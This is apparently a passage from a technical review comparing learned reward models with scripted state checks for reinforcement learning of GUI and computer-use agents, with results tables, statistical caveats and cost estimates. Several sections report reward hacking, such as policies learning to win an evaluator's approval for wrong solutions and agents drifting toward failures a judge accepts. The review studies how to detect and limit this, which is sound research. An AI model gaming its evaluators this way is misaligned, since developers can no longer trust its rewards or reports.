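A reward model trained on earlier agents' attempts may miss a new agent's mistakes. Developers can update it with attempts from the policy being trained, and Hu and colleagues describe WebRL's reward model as an example. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) tested the effect with agents that answer questions by searching. Reward hacking appeared when the reward model stayed fixed, and training it alongside the policy reduced the hacking substantially.

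The new training data still needs correct labels. Li and colleagues retrain MagicGUI-RMS on cases where its two evaluators disagree, but a failure that both wrongly accept never enters that set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator can adapt to each other and converge on a new form of hacking.

A small number of reliable answers may be enough to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned reward when an evaluator answered "yes" to questions about whether its solutions were correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even just 1%, prevented the collapse. A similar approach for GUI agents would be to mix tasks with reliable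 state checks into training with a judge. Those tasks could also show when the judge's verdicts start to drift, as OSWorld's scripts did with CUAJudge.

Developers can also look for hacking directly and change the rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a system that examines groups of agent attempts, sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero, and then recalculates the group's advantages. If the system caught B, B's advantage would return from +0.58 to −1, a change that no linear correction can make. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this figure excludes hacks the system missed.

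## Whether learned rewards train better agents than rules

The most direct way to compare two sources of reward is to train the same agent with each and test both versions on the same tasks. Few studies have done this:

| Study | Rule | Learned reward | Success with the rule | Success with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | OSWorld scripts | SeekJudge | 26.5% | 29.8% |
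| Shi and colleagues | OSWorld scripts | Live verifier | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AndroidWorld scripts | GSAR | 32.8% | 30.2% |
| Cao and colleagues | Checks written by a coding model | VLM judge | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| He and colleagues | Action matching | PRO-CUA's step scorer | 34.7% | 42.4% |

The SeekJudge figures are averages over six pairs of agents, and the PRO-CUA figures are for one agent on one of three benchmarks. Agents trained with learned rewards scored higher than agents trained with state checks in one comparison and lower in three, and no difference exceeded 3.3 points. Learned rewards had a large advantage only over action matching, a much weaker kind of rule.

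### SeekJudge and OSWorld's scripts

Wan and colleagues trained two agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and the operating system's own tools. They trained a separate copy of each agent for every combination of domain and reward source, using 75 steps of GRPO with eight attempts per group. Each domain had 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 different test tasks. OSWorld's scripts measured success on both sets, whichever reward the agent had trained with.

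The table shows average success over the three domains:

| Source of reward | UI-TARS, training tasks | UI-TARS, new tasks | Qwen3-VL, training tasks | Qwen3-VL, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 46.6% | 22.9% | 56.2% | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 38.9% | 28.0% | 48.9% | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 37.7% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 17.6% | 22.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |

Rules gave the best results on the training tasks, and SeekJudge gave the best results on new ones. Its lead on new tasks averaged 3.3 points but varied widely. On Impress, it was 8.4 points for UI-TARS and only about 0.9 for Qwen3-VL. On the operating system tasks, rules did better by 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL.

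The other two judges did worse than SeekJudge. With Qwen3-VL, both scored about 5 points below the rule, so replacing rules with a learned judge can produce a worse agent.

Wan and colleagues repeated three of their runs to see how much results vary by chance. They used the repeats to estimate a standard error of 1.15 points for the average difference, which makes SeekJudge's lead about 2.9 standard errors. Three pairs of runs are very few for such an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval that allows for this runs from about −0.4 to 6.9 points. The lead is therefore probably real but could be close to zero.

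The standard error also covers only differences between runs on the same tasks. The test had 58 tasks, so a lead of 3.3 points is about two tasks. A different selection of tasks could change the result by at least that much.

Wan and colleagues measured test success by testing each agent every 15 steps and averaging all five results, which favours a reward that works quickly. SeekJudge was ahead at every test, but the rule-trained agents were still improving steadily, so a longer run could have produced a different gap.

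### Losing on training tasks and winning on new ones

Wan and colleagues attribute the rule's lead on the training tasks to the use of the same scripts to supply the reward and measure success. An agent trained on a script's output should get better at passing that script. The experiments don't establish why the same agents did worse on new tasks, but there are several plausible reasons.

One possible explanation is memorisation. There were so few training tasks that each came up about 25 times in Chrome and Impress and 50 times in the operating system domain, with eight attempts each time. An agent could learn a fixed series of taps that sets an alarm for 7:30 without learning how to set any other time. The UI-TARS results fit this explanation, since the agents trained with rules beat those trained with OS-Themis by 29 points on the training tasks but by only 0.4 points on new ones.

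Memorisation can explain why a lead on the training tasks didn't carry over to new ones, but it explains less well why the rule-trained agents fell behind SeekJudge's. If memorisation had been damaging their general ability, their success on new tasks should have levelled off or fallen, but it kept rising. The Qwen3-VL agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis also did worse than the rule-trained agents on both sets of tasks, so a reward that leads to less success on training tasks doesn't reliably lead to more on new ones.

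SeekJudge's graded scores may also have helped. When all eight attempts at a task fail, SeekJudge can still reward the one that made the most progress, whereas a script gives the agent nothing to learn from. SeekJudge also lowers the reward for detours and pointless repetition, which are bad habits in any task. But when Wan and colleagues reduced its score to a yes-or-no verdict for UI-TARS on Impress, the agent still reached 35.9% on new tasks, compared with 30.4% when trained with the rule. So graded scores can't fully explain SeekJudge's advantage, at least in that setting.

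SeekJudge may also pass on information from the larger models it was trained to imitate, which may contain more information than a small agent about how unfamiliar software works. The scripts may have penalised valid methods that SeekJudge accepted. No run in the study separates these effects. Training on many more tasks would be a good test of the memorisation theory. If it is right, the agent trained on rule-based rewards should close the gap on new tasks with the one trained on SeekJudge's rewards.

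An agent's training and test success rates also aren't directly comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the agent had memorised. The training rate is an average over the whole run, when the agent chose its outputs with some randomness and had up to 15 steps per attempt. In the tests, it always chose its most likely output and had up to 25 steps.

### How much SeekJudge owed to rules

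SeekJudge's reward depended partly on the scripts it was compared with, because those scripts labelled the roughly 1,000 attempts used to fit its decision trees, which Wan and colleagues call the calibrator. The calibrator's only inputs are five ratings, which don't identify the task, so it can't memorize the answers to particular tasks. It could still learn which kinds of evidence the scripts tend to accept.

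To check this, Wan and colleagues trained UI-TARS on Impress again, using trees fitted to separate benchmark data, part of which scripts had also labelled:

| Reward | New tasks |
|---|---|
| Rules | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge without the calibrator | 36.5% |
| SeekJudge with the calibrator | 38.8% |

SeekJudge kept most of its lead without the calibrator, which is good evidence that it wasn't just reproducing the scripts' standards. However, this was a single run in the setting where its lead was largest. It doesn't show whether SeekJudge would keep its much smaller lead with Qwen3-VL, or its overall lead of 3.3 points, without the calibrator.

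Using OSWorld's scripts for the final test should, if anything, favour the agents trained on those scripts, which makes SeekJudge's win more impressive. But the scripts reject some valid solutions. At the 14% rate that Dong and colleagues found among OSWorld failures, about 10 of every 100 test attempts would be valid solutions marked as failures. That is three times the average difference between agents trained on the two rewards, so if one group produced more of these solutions than the other, the true gap could be much larger or could disappear. People would have to review the test attempts to find out.

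### Comparisons that the rule won

Zhang and colleagues compared GSAR, the judge that uses a marked screenshot of the finished task as an answer key, with AndroidWorld's own scripts. They trained UI-TARS-7B-DPO on 42 of the benchmark's 116 tasks and tested it on all of them. The agent's success rate rose from 26.7% (31 tasks) to 30.2% (35 tasks) with GSAR and to 32.8% (38 tasks) with the scripts.

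GSAR therefore produced a bit more than half of the rule's improvement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the scripts' nearly noiseless rewards. This is plausible, but the gap is only three tasks, and the test included the 42 tasks the agents had trained on. If the rule's extra successes were among those, the result would match the SeekJudge experiment, in which rules also did better on the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for the 74 new tasks, so their results don't show which reward generalises better.

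Cao and colleagues' experiment on WeChat mini-apps, in which training with code checks beat training with a VLM judge by one task, avoids some of these problems. It trained a larger agent, with 32 billion parameters, on 969 tasks. The test tasks were all new, and people judged the results, so the final test didn't rely on either source of reward.

If the two results are treated as independent samples, the data are compatible with either reward leading by about ten points. The code checks could also give partial credit, while the judge's verdict was only pass or fail. Any advantage Cao and colleagues got from partial credit was too small to produce a clear win for code. In the SeekJudge experiment, the learned reward had the finer scores.

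*MobileRL* (2025) describes a less direct comparison. The researchers trained an agent on two sets of phone tasks at the same time. Scripts provided the reward for AndroidWorld, and a trained VLM provided it for AndroidLab. The VLM was 86% accurate on 1,000 attempts with verified labels. The agent's training curve was smoother on AndroidWorld, which the researchers attribute to the scripts. Because the tasks also differed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the tasks.

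Sumyk and Kosovan tested an agent on OSWorld but did not train one on the verdicts of OSWorld's scripts. Neither did the *VeriCUA* study with the trained Judge. The gains in both studies show that learned rewards can improve an agent, but not whether rules would have done better.

### PRO-CUA and action matching

He et al. worked with live websites, where no state checks were available. They compared PRO-CUA's step scorer with an action-matching rule, which rewarded the agent for repeating actions from its own successful attempts, including any unnecessary ones.

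In the most controlled comparison, the agents trained on the same screens, all from successful attempts. The 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, was 27.5% before training. It rose to 34.7% with the rule, 36.6% with Qwen3-VL-4B as the scorer and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. The learned scorers therefore produced slightly better agents even when training used only screens that the rule could handle, though a difference of about two points could be due to chance.

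The full version of PRO-CUA also trained on screens from failed attempts, where the rule has no reference action. The results were as follows:

| Agent | Benchmark | Before training | Rule | PRO-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | WebVoyager | 27.5% | 34.7% | 42.4% |
| 4 billion parameters | Mind2Web-Live | 18.1% | 27.8% | 34.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | Online-Mind2Web | 16.7% | 29.9% | 28.8% |
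| 8 billion parameters | WebVoyager | 25.6% | 33.8% | 43.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Mind2Web-Live | 20.8% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | Online-Mind2Web | 12.2% | 26.2% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA scored higher than the rule in five of the six comparisons. The rule led by 1.1 points with the smaller agent on Online-Mind2Web, but PRO-CUA led there with the larger agent. PRO-CUA's biggest leads were on WebVoyager, the benchmark from which the training tasks were derived. The percentages on Mind2Web-Live are consistent with a test of only 72 tasks, in which case PRO-CUA's seemingly substantial lead there would be five tasks for the smaller agent and four for the larger one.

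For the smaller agent on WebVoyager, PRO-CUA's 7.7-point lead shrank to about a quarter of that size when both methods used the same screens. The rest of the lead came with the extra screens, so the learned scorer seems to help mainly by letting the agent learn from more of its experience. It isn't clear whether screens from failed attempts are especially valuable or whether any extra screens would have helped as much. An experiment with equal numbers of screens from successful and failed attempts could answer this.

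This advantage is over action matching, not rules in general. A state check is also a rule, but it can score a failed attempt without reference actions, so PRO-CUA's results don't show that a step scorer is better than a reliable state check.

GPT-5 judged success in all of these tests by reading the agent's full trajectory and screenshots. If its mistakes affected every agent equally, they would make the true differences look smaller. The more serious risk is that training an agent on one model's approval produces failures that another model marks as successes. About 60% of the attempts failed, so if GPT-5 accepted ten percentage points more of PRO-CUA's failures than of the rule-trained agent's, this would add about six points to PRO-CUA's score, which is most of its lead on WebVoyager. There is no particular evidence that this happened, and the scorer from a different model family worked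 as well as GPT-5-mini, but only human review of the attempts could rule it out.

### Larger models, more tasks and longer training

All the agents with known sizes in these comparisons had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest training set was the 969 mini-app tasks. CUA-Gym trained models with up to 397 billion parameters on 10,858 tasks with machine-written checks. A limited search found no study that compares a learned reward with such checks at that scale.

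The results could change with scale. With thousands of tasks, an agent repeats each one less often and has less chance to memorise it. If memorisation was why SeekJudge's agents did better on new tasks, that advantage should shrink. Longer training also gives an agent more time to find failures that a judge accepts, which was already a serious problem with CUAJudge after 75 steps.

A stronger agent succeeds more often, so a larger share of the rewards it gets from a judge are for real successes. Learned rewards can also be used to train agents on tasks that have no working check. The comparisons with state checks all used tasks that code could score, so they didn't measure the benefit of this wider coverage.

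CUA-Gym would be a good place to run the missing experiment. Both rewards could be computed on its tasks, since CUA-Gym already scored attempts with code and a VLM judge during filtering. For the final test, humans could judge the agents' attempts at a separate set of new tasks.

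## Whether step scores add to a final verdict

Supporters of learned rewards disagree about whether an agent should learn from step scores as well as from a verdict on the whole attempt. Step scores carry more information, since a 20-step attempt gets 20 of them and only one verdict. They can separate better failures from worse ones when every attempt in a GRPO group gets a verdict of 0. But each score is less reliable than a verdict and may reward activity that only looks like progress. In attempt B of the alarm example, opening the clock app, entering 7:30 and saving all look useful, yet the alarm rings at weekends.

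### One average or a score for each step

Wan and colleagues tested three versions of SeekJudge's reward by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on Impress tasks:

| SeekJudge reward | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 35.9% |
| Continuous trajectory score | 33.6% |
| Continuous trajectory score plus average step score | 38.8% |

Adding the average step score to the continuous score raised success by 5.2 points. But the continuous score alone had done worse than the plain verdict, so the full reward beat the plain verdict by only 2.9 points. Repeated runs in this study had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 2.9-point lead could easily be chance, and even the 5.2-point gain is only suggestive.

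In the version with average step scores, the attempt reward is the trajectory score plus twice the mean step score, and every step gets the same advantage:

advantage of every step = (attempt reward − mean over attempts) / standard deviation over attempts

Wan and colleagues also tried a stronger variant, in which each step's own score counts again:

step reward = attempt reward + 2 × that step's score

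advantage of the step = (step reward − mean over all steps in the group) / standard deviation over all steps in the group

Suppose attempts A and B take six steps each and have trajectory scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Saving the alarm in A scores +0.15, selecting the wrong days in B scores −0.15, and every other step scores 0. The attempt rewards are then 0.95 and 0.25. In a group with only these two attempts, the advantages are:

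| Step | Averaged step scores | Separate step scores |
|---|---|---|
| A saves the alarm | +1 | +1.57 |
| A's other steps | +1 | +0.84 |
| B selects the wrong days | −1 | −1.57 |
| B's other steps | −1 | −0.84 |

The stronger variant penalises the mistake almost twice as much as it penalises B's correct steps. Those correct steps still get a negative advantage because the attempt reward outweighs their own scores.

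This precision only helps if SeekJudge identifies the right step. If it attributes B's failure to entering 7:30 instead of selecting the wrong days, the mean step score and the averaged advantages stay the same. But under the stronger variant, entering the correct time gets −1.57 and selecting the wrong days gets only −0.84. Such mistakes are a concern because SeekJudge-9B found only a third of the errors in CUAStepBench's difficult attempts.

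The stronger variant changed success on new tasks by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Agent | Chrome | Impress | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 | +0.3 |

The operating system domain has only 12 test tasks, so each of the two largest changes amounts to about one task. The average change over all six settings is −1.6 points, with a standard error of 1.15. The experiment therefore found no benefit from separate step scores, but it didn't establish that they do harm. Success on the training tasks didn't improve either, so a failure to generalise can't explain the result.

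### ADMIRE: milestones on top of a rule

Other systems use a script for the final verdict and a model only to score the steps. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ADMIRE, trained on AndroidWorld with the benchmark's own rule as the outcome reward.

GPT-4o lists the milestones in a successful attempt, such as "alarm time set to 7:30", and revises the list when the agent finds a better route. A small text model then compares the description of each action with the next milestone, and counts the milestone as reached if the two are similar enough. The agent has to reach milestones in order. In B, selecting every day shouldn't match "Monday to Friday selected", so saving the wrong alarm should earn no milestone credit. This depends on the text model distinguishing the two, and it was right on about 81% of 500 test pairs.

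ADMIRE treats successes and failures differently:

- **Successful attempt:** only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward.
- **Failed attempt:** every step earns the share of milestones that the attempt reached, and steps that reach one earn a bonus of up to 0.5.

The milestone reward has a starting weight of 0.3, so it can add at most 0.45 to a step in a failed attempt. A successful attempt gets 1 from the rule, so partial progress can't outscore success. With a weight of 0.9, the maximum would be 1.35, so a step in a failed attempt could score higher than an ordinary step in a successful one. This may be why the agent did worse at that weight.

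Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE with the rule alone and with GPT-4o scoring every step:

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter agent | 7-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Rule only | 26.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o step scores | 27.5% | 36.2% |
| ADMIRE | 31.0% | 44.0% |

Each agent completed about five more of the 116 tasks when trained with ADMIRE than with the rule alone. When trained with the GPT-4o scores, which also had a weight of 0.3 and so were probably added to the rule's verdict, the smaller agent completed one more task than with the rule alone, and the larger one completed four fewer.

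The team emphasises its results on hard tasks, where the larger agent succeeded on 19.0% (four tasks) with ADMIRE and 9.5% (two tasks) with the rule alone. The rule's results by difficulty also add up to 42 successes, while its overall score implies 46, so the breakdown is weak evidence.

The most informative test changed which attempts earned credit for general progress. Removing this credit from failed attempts hurt the agent's performance more than any other change. Extending it to successful attempts also hurt performance, probably because it rewarded their unnecessary steps. ADMIRE needs a successful attempt before it can list any milestones, so it can't help with a task the agent has never completed.

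### Adding a separate step advantage

*StainFlow* also keeps AndroidWorld's rule, but it calculates the advantages for outcomes and steps separately:

advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × step advantage

The outcome advantage compares attempts with each other, as usual in GRPO. The step advantage is how far a step's score is above or below the mean for all the steps in the group, in standard deviations.

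Step scores have more influence when success is rare. If four of eight attempts succeed, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −1, so a correct action in it is reinforced only if its step score is more than two standard deviations above average. If only one attempt succeeds, each failure has an advantage of −0.38, and the score needs to be only 0.76 standard deviations above average. If all eight fail, the rule-based verdict provides no training signal and the step scores alone determine the update. Step scores help most in this case, but nothing offsets their errors.

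StainFlow bases its scores on things in the instruction that a screenshot can confirm, such as the 7:30 entry and its weekday label. A VLM tracks whether each one is visible, and its visibility score fades gradually after it leaves the screen. The VLM also looks for key steps, which establish something new about the task, using relevant screenshots from anywhere in the attempt:

step score = 0.4 × average visibility + 0.6 × (1 for a key step, otherwise 0)

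The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B with this reward and with several alternatives, all added to the same rule. GUI-Critic-R1 is a separate model that judges each action from its immediate context. The other methods used VLMs of two sizes:

| Step scores added to the rule | 9-billion-parameter VLM | 27-billion-parameter VLM |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| OS-Themis | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| StainFlow | 60.3% | 62.3% |

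The agent scored 48.3% before training, 54.3% with the rule alone and 56.0% with GUI-Critic-R1. All seven agents trained with step scores did better than the one trained with the rule alone, by about two to nine tasks. The consistency is encouraging, but all seven comparisons use the same rule-only result, so if that run scored low by chance, every method would look better than it is. The version of ADMIRE in this test also gave milestones the same credit in successful and failed attempts.

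Visibility alone was a poor measure of progress. Using it without key steps raised the average step score of failed attempts from 0.41 to 0.62 and lowered the agent's success rate to 56.0%. B shows why, since the 7:30 entry remains visible even though the alarm repeats on the wrong days.

### Adaptive groups on OSWorld

*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* uses the same advantage formula with OSWorld's scripts as the outcome reward. For each group of actions that serve one subgoal, a VLM rates how well each action worked and helped the subgoal, then how much the subgoal helped the overall task:

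step score = action score × group score

The multiplication guards against rewarding actions that don't advance the task. Suppose an agent creates a calendar event instead of an alarm. Each action may help create the event, but if the VLM rates the group of steps as redundant, no step in it can score above 0.2, and if it rates the group as harmful, every step scores 0.

The researchers trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks in three applications. These are averages over three runs:

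| Reward | Chrome | Impress | Calc | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 22.6% |
| Scripts only | 37.0% | 41.6% | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Scripts and SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3% | 41.1% | 14.9% | 31.4% |
| Scripts and adaptive-group scores | 43.4% | 43.3% | 17.0% | 34.5% |

Adaptive-group scores added 4.1 points to the scripts' result, with the largest gain in Chrome. SeekJudge's step scores added only 1.0, which could easily be chance. The paper also reports single-run results, where the lead is 4.9 points. Those results are higher than the three-run average for every method in every application, which would be very unlikely if the researchers had picked the runs at random, so the averages are a better guide.

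The percentages are consistent with a test on all of OSWorld's roughly 140 tasks for these applications. If so, the 4.1-point gain is about six tasks, and the agents had trained on some of the test tasks.

### Step scores without a final verdict

*PROGRM* replaces the final verdict with increases in estimated progress. The researchers compared it with a learned outcome model on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app:

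| Reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Outcome model | 88 (58.7%) |
| Progress, with labels from successful attempts | 89 (59.3%) |
| Progress, with labels from the environment's milestones | 93 (62.0%) |

Only the version with milestones built into the test environment had a noticeable lead, and most software doesn't provide such milestones. The outcome model was also a weak baseline. It accepted 53% of failed attempts, while the two progress models accepted 18% and 4% when the researchers used them to judge success. The better agent's lead may therefore come from more accurate judgments of the final result, with more frequent rewards making little difference.

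Chen and colleagues tested GUI-Shepherd against a stronger baseline. They call this baseline an outcome reward model, but its reward came from AndroidWorld's programmatic check. PPO training with that check raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 32.8% to 37.0%, and a GRPO-based method reached the same score. PPO with GUI-Shepherd's step scores reached 40.5%, four more tasks than the baseline, although its reward included no final verdict. This is a second case, after SeekJudge, in which a learned reward produced a better agent than state checks did.

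However, people had labelled 26,000 steps from AndroidWorld, the test benchmark, to train the scorer, which gave it a lot of information that the check didn't have. Chen and colleagues also used the scorer as the starting point for PPO's value model. If the value model for the agent trained with the check didn't start this way, that may explain part of the gap.

### Why the results differ

The kind of final verdict that step scores are added to may be part of the explanation. SeekJudge's trajectory score already gives credit for partial progress, unlike a script's 0 or 1, so step scores had less to add in the experiments by Wan and colleagues. This can't be the whole explanation, because SeekJudge's step scores also added little to the verdicts from OSWorld's scripts.

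Which steps get rewarded seems to matter more. The mixed designs with the largest gains were selective. ADMIRE rewards only milestones in successful attempts, StainFlow gives most of the weight to key steps, and the adaptive-group method gives little credit for work on a redundant subgoal and none for work on a harmful one. In ADMIRE's experiments, the larger agent did worse when GPT-4o scored every step than when it was trained with the rule alone. If a reliable script is available, adding selective step scores at a modest weight looks worthwhile. Averaging is safer when the scorer often blames the wrong step.

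The studies also differed in how they tested generalisation. Wan and colleagues used separate test tasks, whereas StainFlow's training and test tasks came from the same templates with different details. Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that the benefit can carry over to new tasks. On MobileMiniWob++, a separate benchmark of 92 tasks, ADMIRE beat the rule alone by 2.0 points with the smaller agent and 10.0 with the larger one. The larger gap needs some caution because training with the rule alone lowered that agent's score from 57.6% to 51.1%, while training with ADMIRE raised it only from 57.6% to 61.1%.

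## Coverage and cost at training scale

A somewhat less accurate reward can be the better choice if it works on many more tasks or costs much less. Scale is the most common argument for learned evaluators. Sun and colleagues argue in their OSReward paper that neither hand-written checks nor human labels can keep up with the number of attempts, which leaves judging by models as "the only practical route". This argument involves coverage, upkeep, price, speed and use of data, not all of which favour learned evaluators.

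### What each kind of reward can score

State checks and screenshot judges fail on different tasks:

| Task or attempt | State check | Screenshot judge |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended result, such as a drawing | No, because nobody can list the acceptable results | Yes |
| Order on a live shopping site | No, because outsiders can't read the shop's database | Yes, if a page shows the order |
| Old recording of an attempt | No, because there is no machine left to inspect | Yes |
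| File changed in the background | Yes | No, because the record has no evidence of it |
| Setting that the final screen doesn't show | Yes | Only if an earlier screenshot shows it |

A live verifier can score most of these while the device is still running. VeriCUA, a verifier built by Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, chooses whether to operate the interface or run code to check each requirement it has not yet confirmed. It can use only the recorded evidence when it scores an old recording.

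On live websites, a judge solves only the scoring problem. He et al. had to leave sites that block automated visitors out of both training and testing. An agent also can't place the same real order 16 times to produce the group of attempts that GRPO compares.

Code can now check more tasks than is usually argued. In June 2026, Sumyk and Kosovan wrote that open-ended desktop environments rarely provide machine-readable rewards. Two months later, *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, described about 40,000 tasks with executable checks. In some of these tasks, the agent has to ask a simulated user for information missing from the instruction, and the check still examines only the final state. The developers build long workflows in phases, checking the state at the end of each phase and using it as the starting point for the next.

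Judges still make it easier to add new applications. Wang and colleagues compare CUA-Gym with Gym-Anything, a dataset that scores attempts with a VLM and a checklist. Gym-Anything covers 193 environments to CUA-Gym's 110, but CUA-Gym has more than four times as many tasks.

A judge can also rate qualities that a final-state check does not measure, such as whether the agent wasted steps. So far, judges do this poorly. Annotators rated 440 successful attempts in OSReward on a three-level scale for efficiency and a two-level scale for how well the actions matched the request. GPT-5.5, the best judge overall, averaged 68.2% accuracy across the efficiency levels, where random guessing would average 33%, and 58.7% across the matching levels, where guessing would average 50%.

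### What breaks when software changes

If an update to the clock app renames the field that stores an alarm's repeat days, the state check may give every attempt a 0. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical rewards, so the broken check wastes attempts but doesn't reinforce the wrong behaviour. An outdated answer stored in the check, such as the name of a former chief executive, does more damage because the check penalises the correct answer and rewards the old one.

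Freezing the software prevents both problems, but the agent then trains on an old version. DigiRL's results on live shopping sites showed how quickly an agent that is no longer trained can become outdated.

Repairs can take longer than writing the original checks. About ten people spent two months repairing OSWorld. If they worked full time, at 160 hours a month, the repairs averaged almost nine hours for each of its 369 tasks. A public benchmark probably needs more careful repair than a training set, since developers can drop broken tasks from a training set.

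Most updates won't break a judge, but its error rates can change as the agent learns, as CUAJudge's did. Measuring them again requires reliable labels. OSReward's labels took about 47 minutes of human work per attempt, so labelling 100 new attempts to that standard would take almost 80 hours.

### The price of a verdict

Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of judging a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task:

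200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts

The first column of figures is theirs, and the other two follow from it:

| Judge | 51,200 verdicts | One verdict | One million verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $4,000 | 7.8 cents | $78,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2,300 | 4.5 cents | $45,000 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $68 | 0.13 cents | $1,300 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 may be too low. The same paper reports a cost of about $100 for judging all 1,019 benchmark attempts with it, and at that rate the training run would cost about $5,000. The cheaper judge is also less accurate, scoring 60.2% on OSReward's hard set compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

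Whether these prices are too high depends on the rest of the budget. Each SeekJudge training run used 4,800 attempts and took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. Assuming each GPU costs $2 an hour, the hardware for one run costs about $384. Verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 would add about $375, almost doubling the cost, while verdicts from OS-Shepherd-9B would add about $6.

Large developers need many more verdicts, even before training starts. The Qwen-CUA team ran eight trial attempts at each candidate task to find ones of suitable difficulty. If it did this for all 40,000 tasks, judging the 320,000 attempts would cost $25,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $425 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A company with access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors could probably afford either, but a university group might not be able to afford the $25,000.

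Some designs cost more because they call the reward model several times per attempt. ZeroGUI queries its judge four times per attempt. A scorer that judges every step separately would make about a million calls for 51,200 attempts of 20 steps, though each call could be shorter. With so many calls, it matters whether a small scorer is good enough, and PRO-CUA worked about as well with a 4-billion-parameter scorer as with GPT-5-mini.

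### When a check pays for itself

A state check has the opposite cost structure. An expert or coding agent writes it once, and running it costs almost nothing. Over a whole project, checks are cheaper when:

tasks × (writing cost + upkeep) < judge set-up cost + verdicts × price per verdict

Writing cost and upkeep are per task. Set-up includes any labelling, training and testing that the judge needs. If upkeep and set-up cost nothing, the break-even point is:

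attempts per task = writing cost / price per verdict

Wang and colleagues say only that writing a task by hand takes an expert hours. The table below therefore assumes $150 for a check by an expert (three hours at $50) and $5 for one by a coding agent. It shows how many attempts a task needs before its check becomes cheaper than a judge:

| Assumed writing cost | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | OS-Shepherd-9B |
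|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $150 | 1,920 | 3,340 | 113,000 |
| Coding agent, $5 | 64 | 111 | 3,760 |

If no task repeats in the 51,200-verdict example, each task gets 16 attempts. A coding agent's check would then become cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8 after four such runs and cheaper than OS-Shepherd-9B after about 235. The SeekJudge experiments reused a few tasks many times, giving each roughly 200 to 400 attempts. With that many attempts, a coding agent's check would cost less than either expensive judge but more than OS-Shepherd-9B.

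These figures probably overstate the cost of expert checks, because the estimate of "hours" also covers the instruction and the starting state, which a judge doesn't replace. If the check is a third of the work, the break-even point for experts is also a third as high. Upkeep would raise the cost, though. A repair on the scale of OSWorld's would add about $430 per task at the same hourly rate, nearly quadrupling the original $150.

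Sharing also affects the cost comparison. Many teams can use CUA-Gym's tasks, which spreads the cost of writing them over more attempts, but OS-Shepherd-9B is also open, so its users don't have to train their own judge. Under these assumptions, a cheap open judge usually costs less than writing new checks. The reason to pay for new checks is to get better rewards where the checks are more accurate than the judge.

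### Delay and long attempts

A judge can also slow training. When Wan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with SeekJudge and started judging only after an attempt ended, each round of interaction took 58.5 seconds, including 18.3 seconds of overhead, mostly spent waiting for the judge.

SeekJudge can do much of its work without waiting for later actions. It can describe what a click changed as soon as the next screenshot arrives, while the environment carries out further actions and the agent's GPUs would otherwise be idle. Only the final search for evidence has to wait until the end. This overlap cut the overhead to 7.9 seconds and the whole round to 48.8 seconds. The judge's server handles the scheduling, so developers don't have to change their training code.

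A live verifier can't save as much time because it needs the finished state. *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a partial solution, in which some machines prepare or run other tasks while the evaluator inspects a finished one.

Long attempts can also exceed the amount of text and images that a judge can read at once. For an attempt with 52 images, Wan and colleagues estimated the largest single request that each judge makes, then extended the trend to a limit of 128,000 tokens (the units in which models process input):

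| Judge | Largest request at 52 images | Images at the 128,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 12,000 tokens | About 700 |
| OS-Themis | 48,000 tokens | About 160 |
| CUAJudge | 80,000 tokens | About 90 |

SeekJudge's largest request is therefore between a sixth and a quarter the size of the others'. This matters for current agents because Qwen-CUA averaged 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0. With one screenshot per turn, an average attempt would exceed the limit for OS-Themis and CUAJudge. A judge can read only some of the screenshots, but the five that OSReward's judges receive would cover about 2% of such an attempt.

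### Learning from failed attempts

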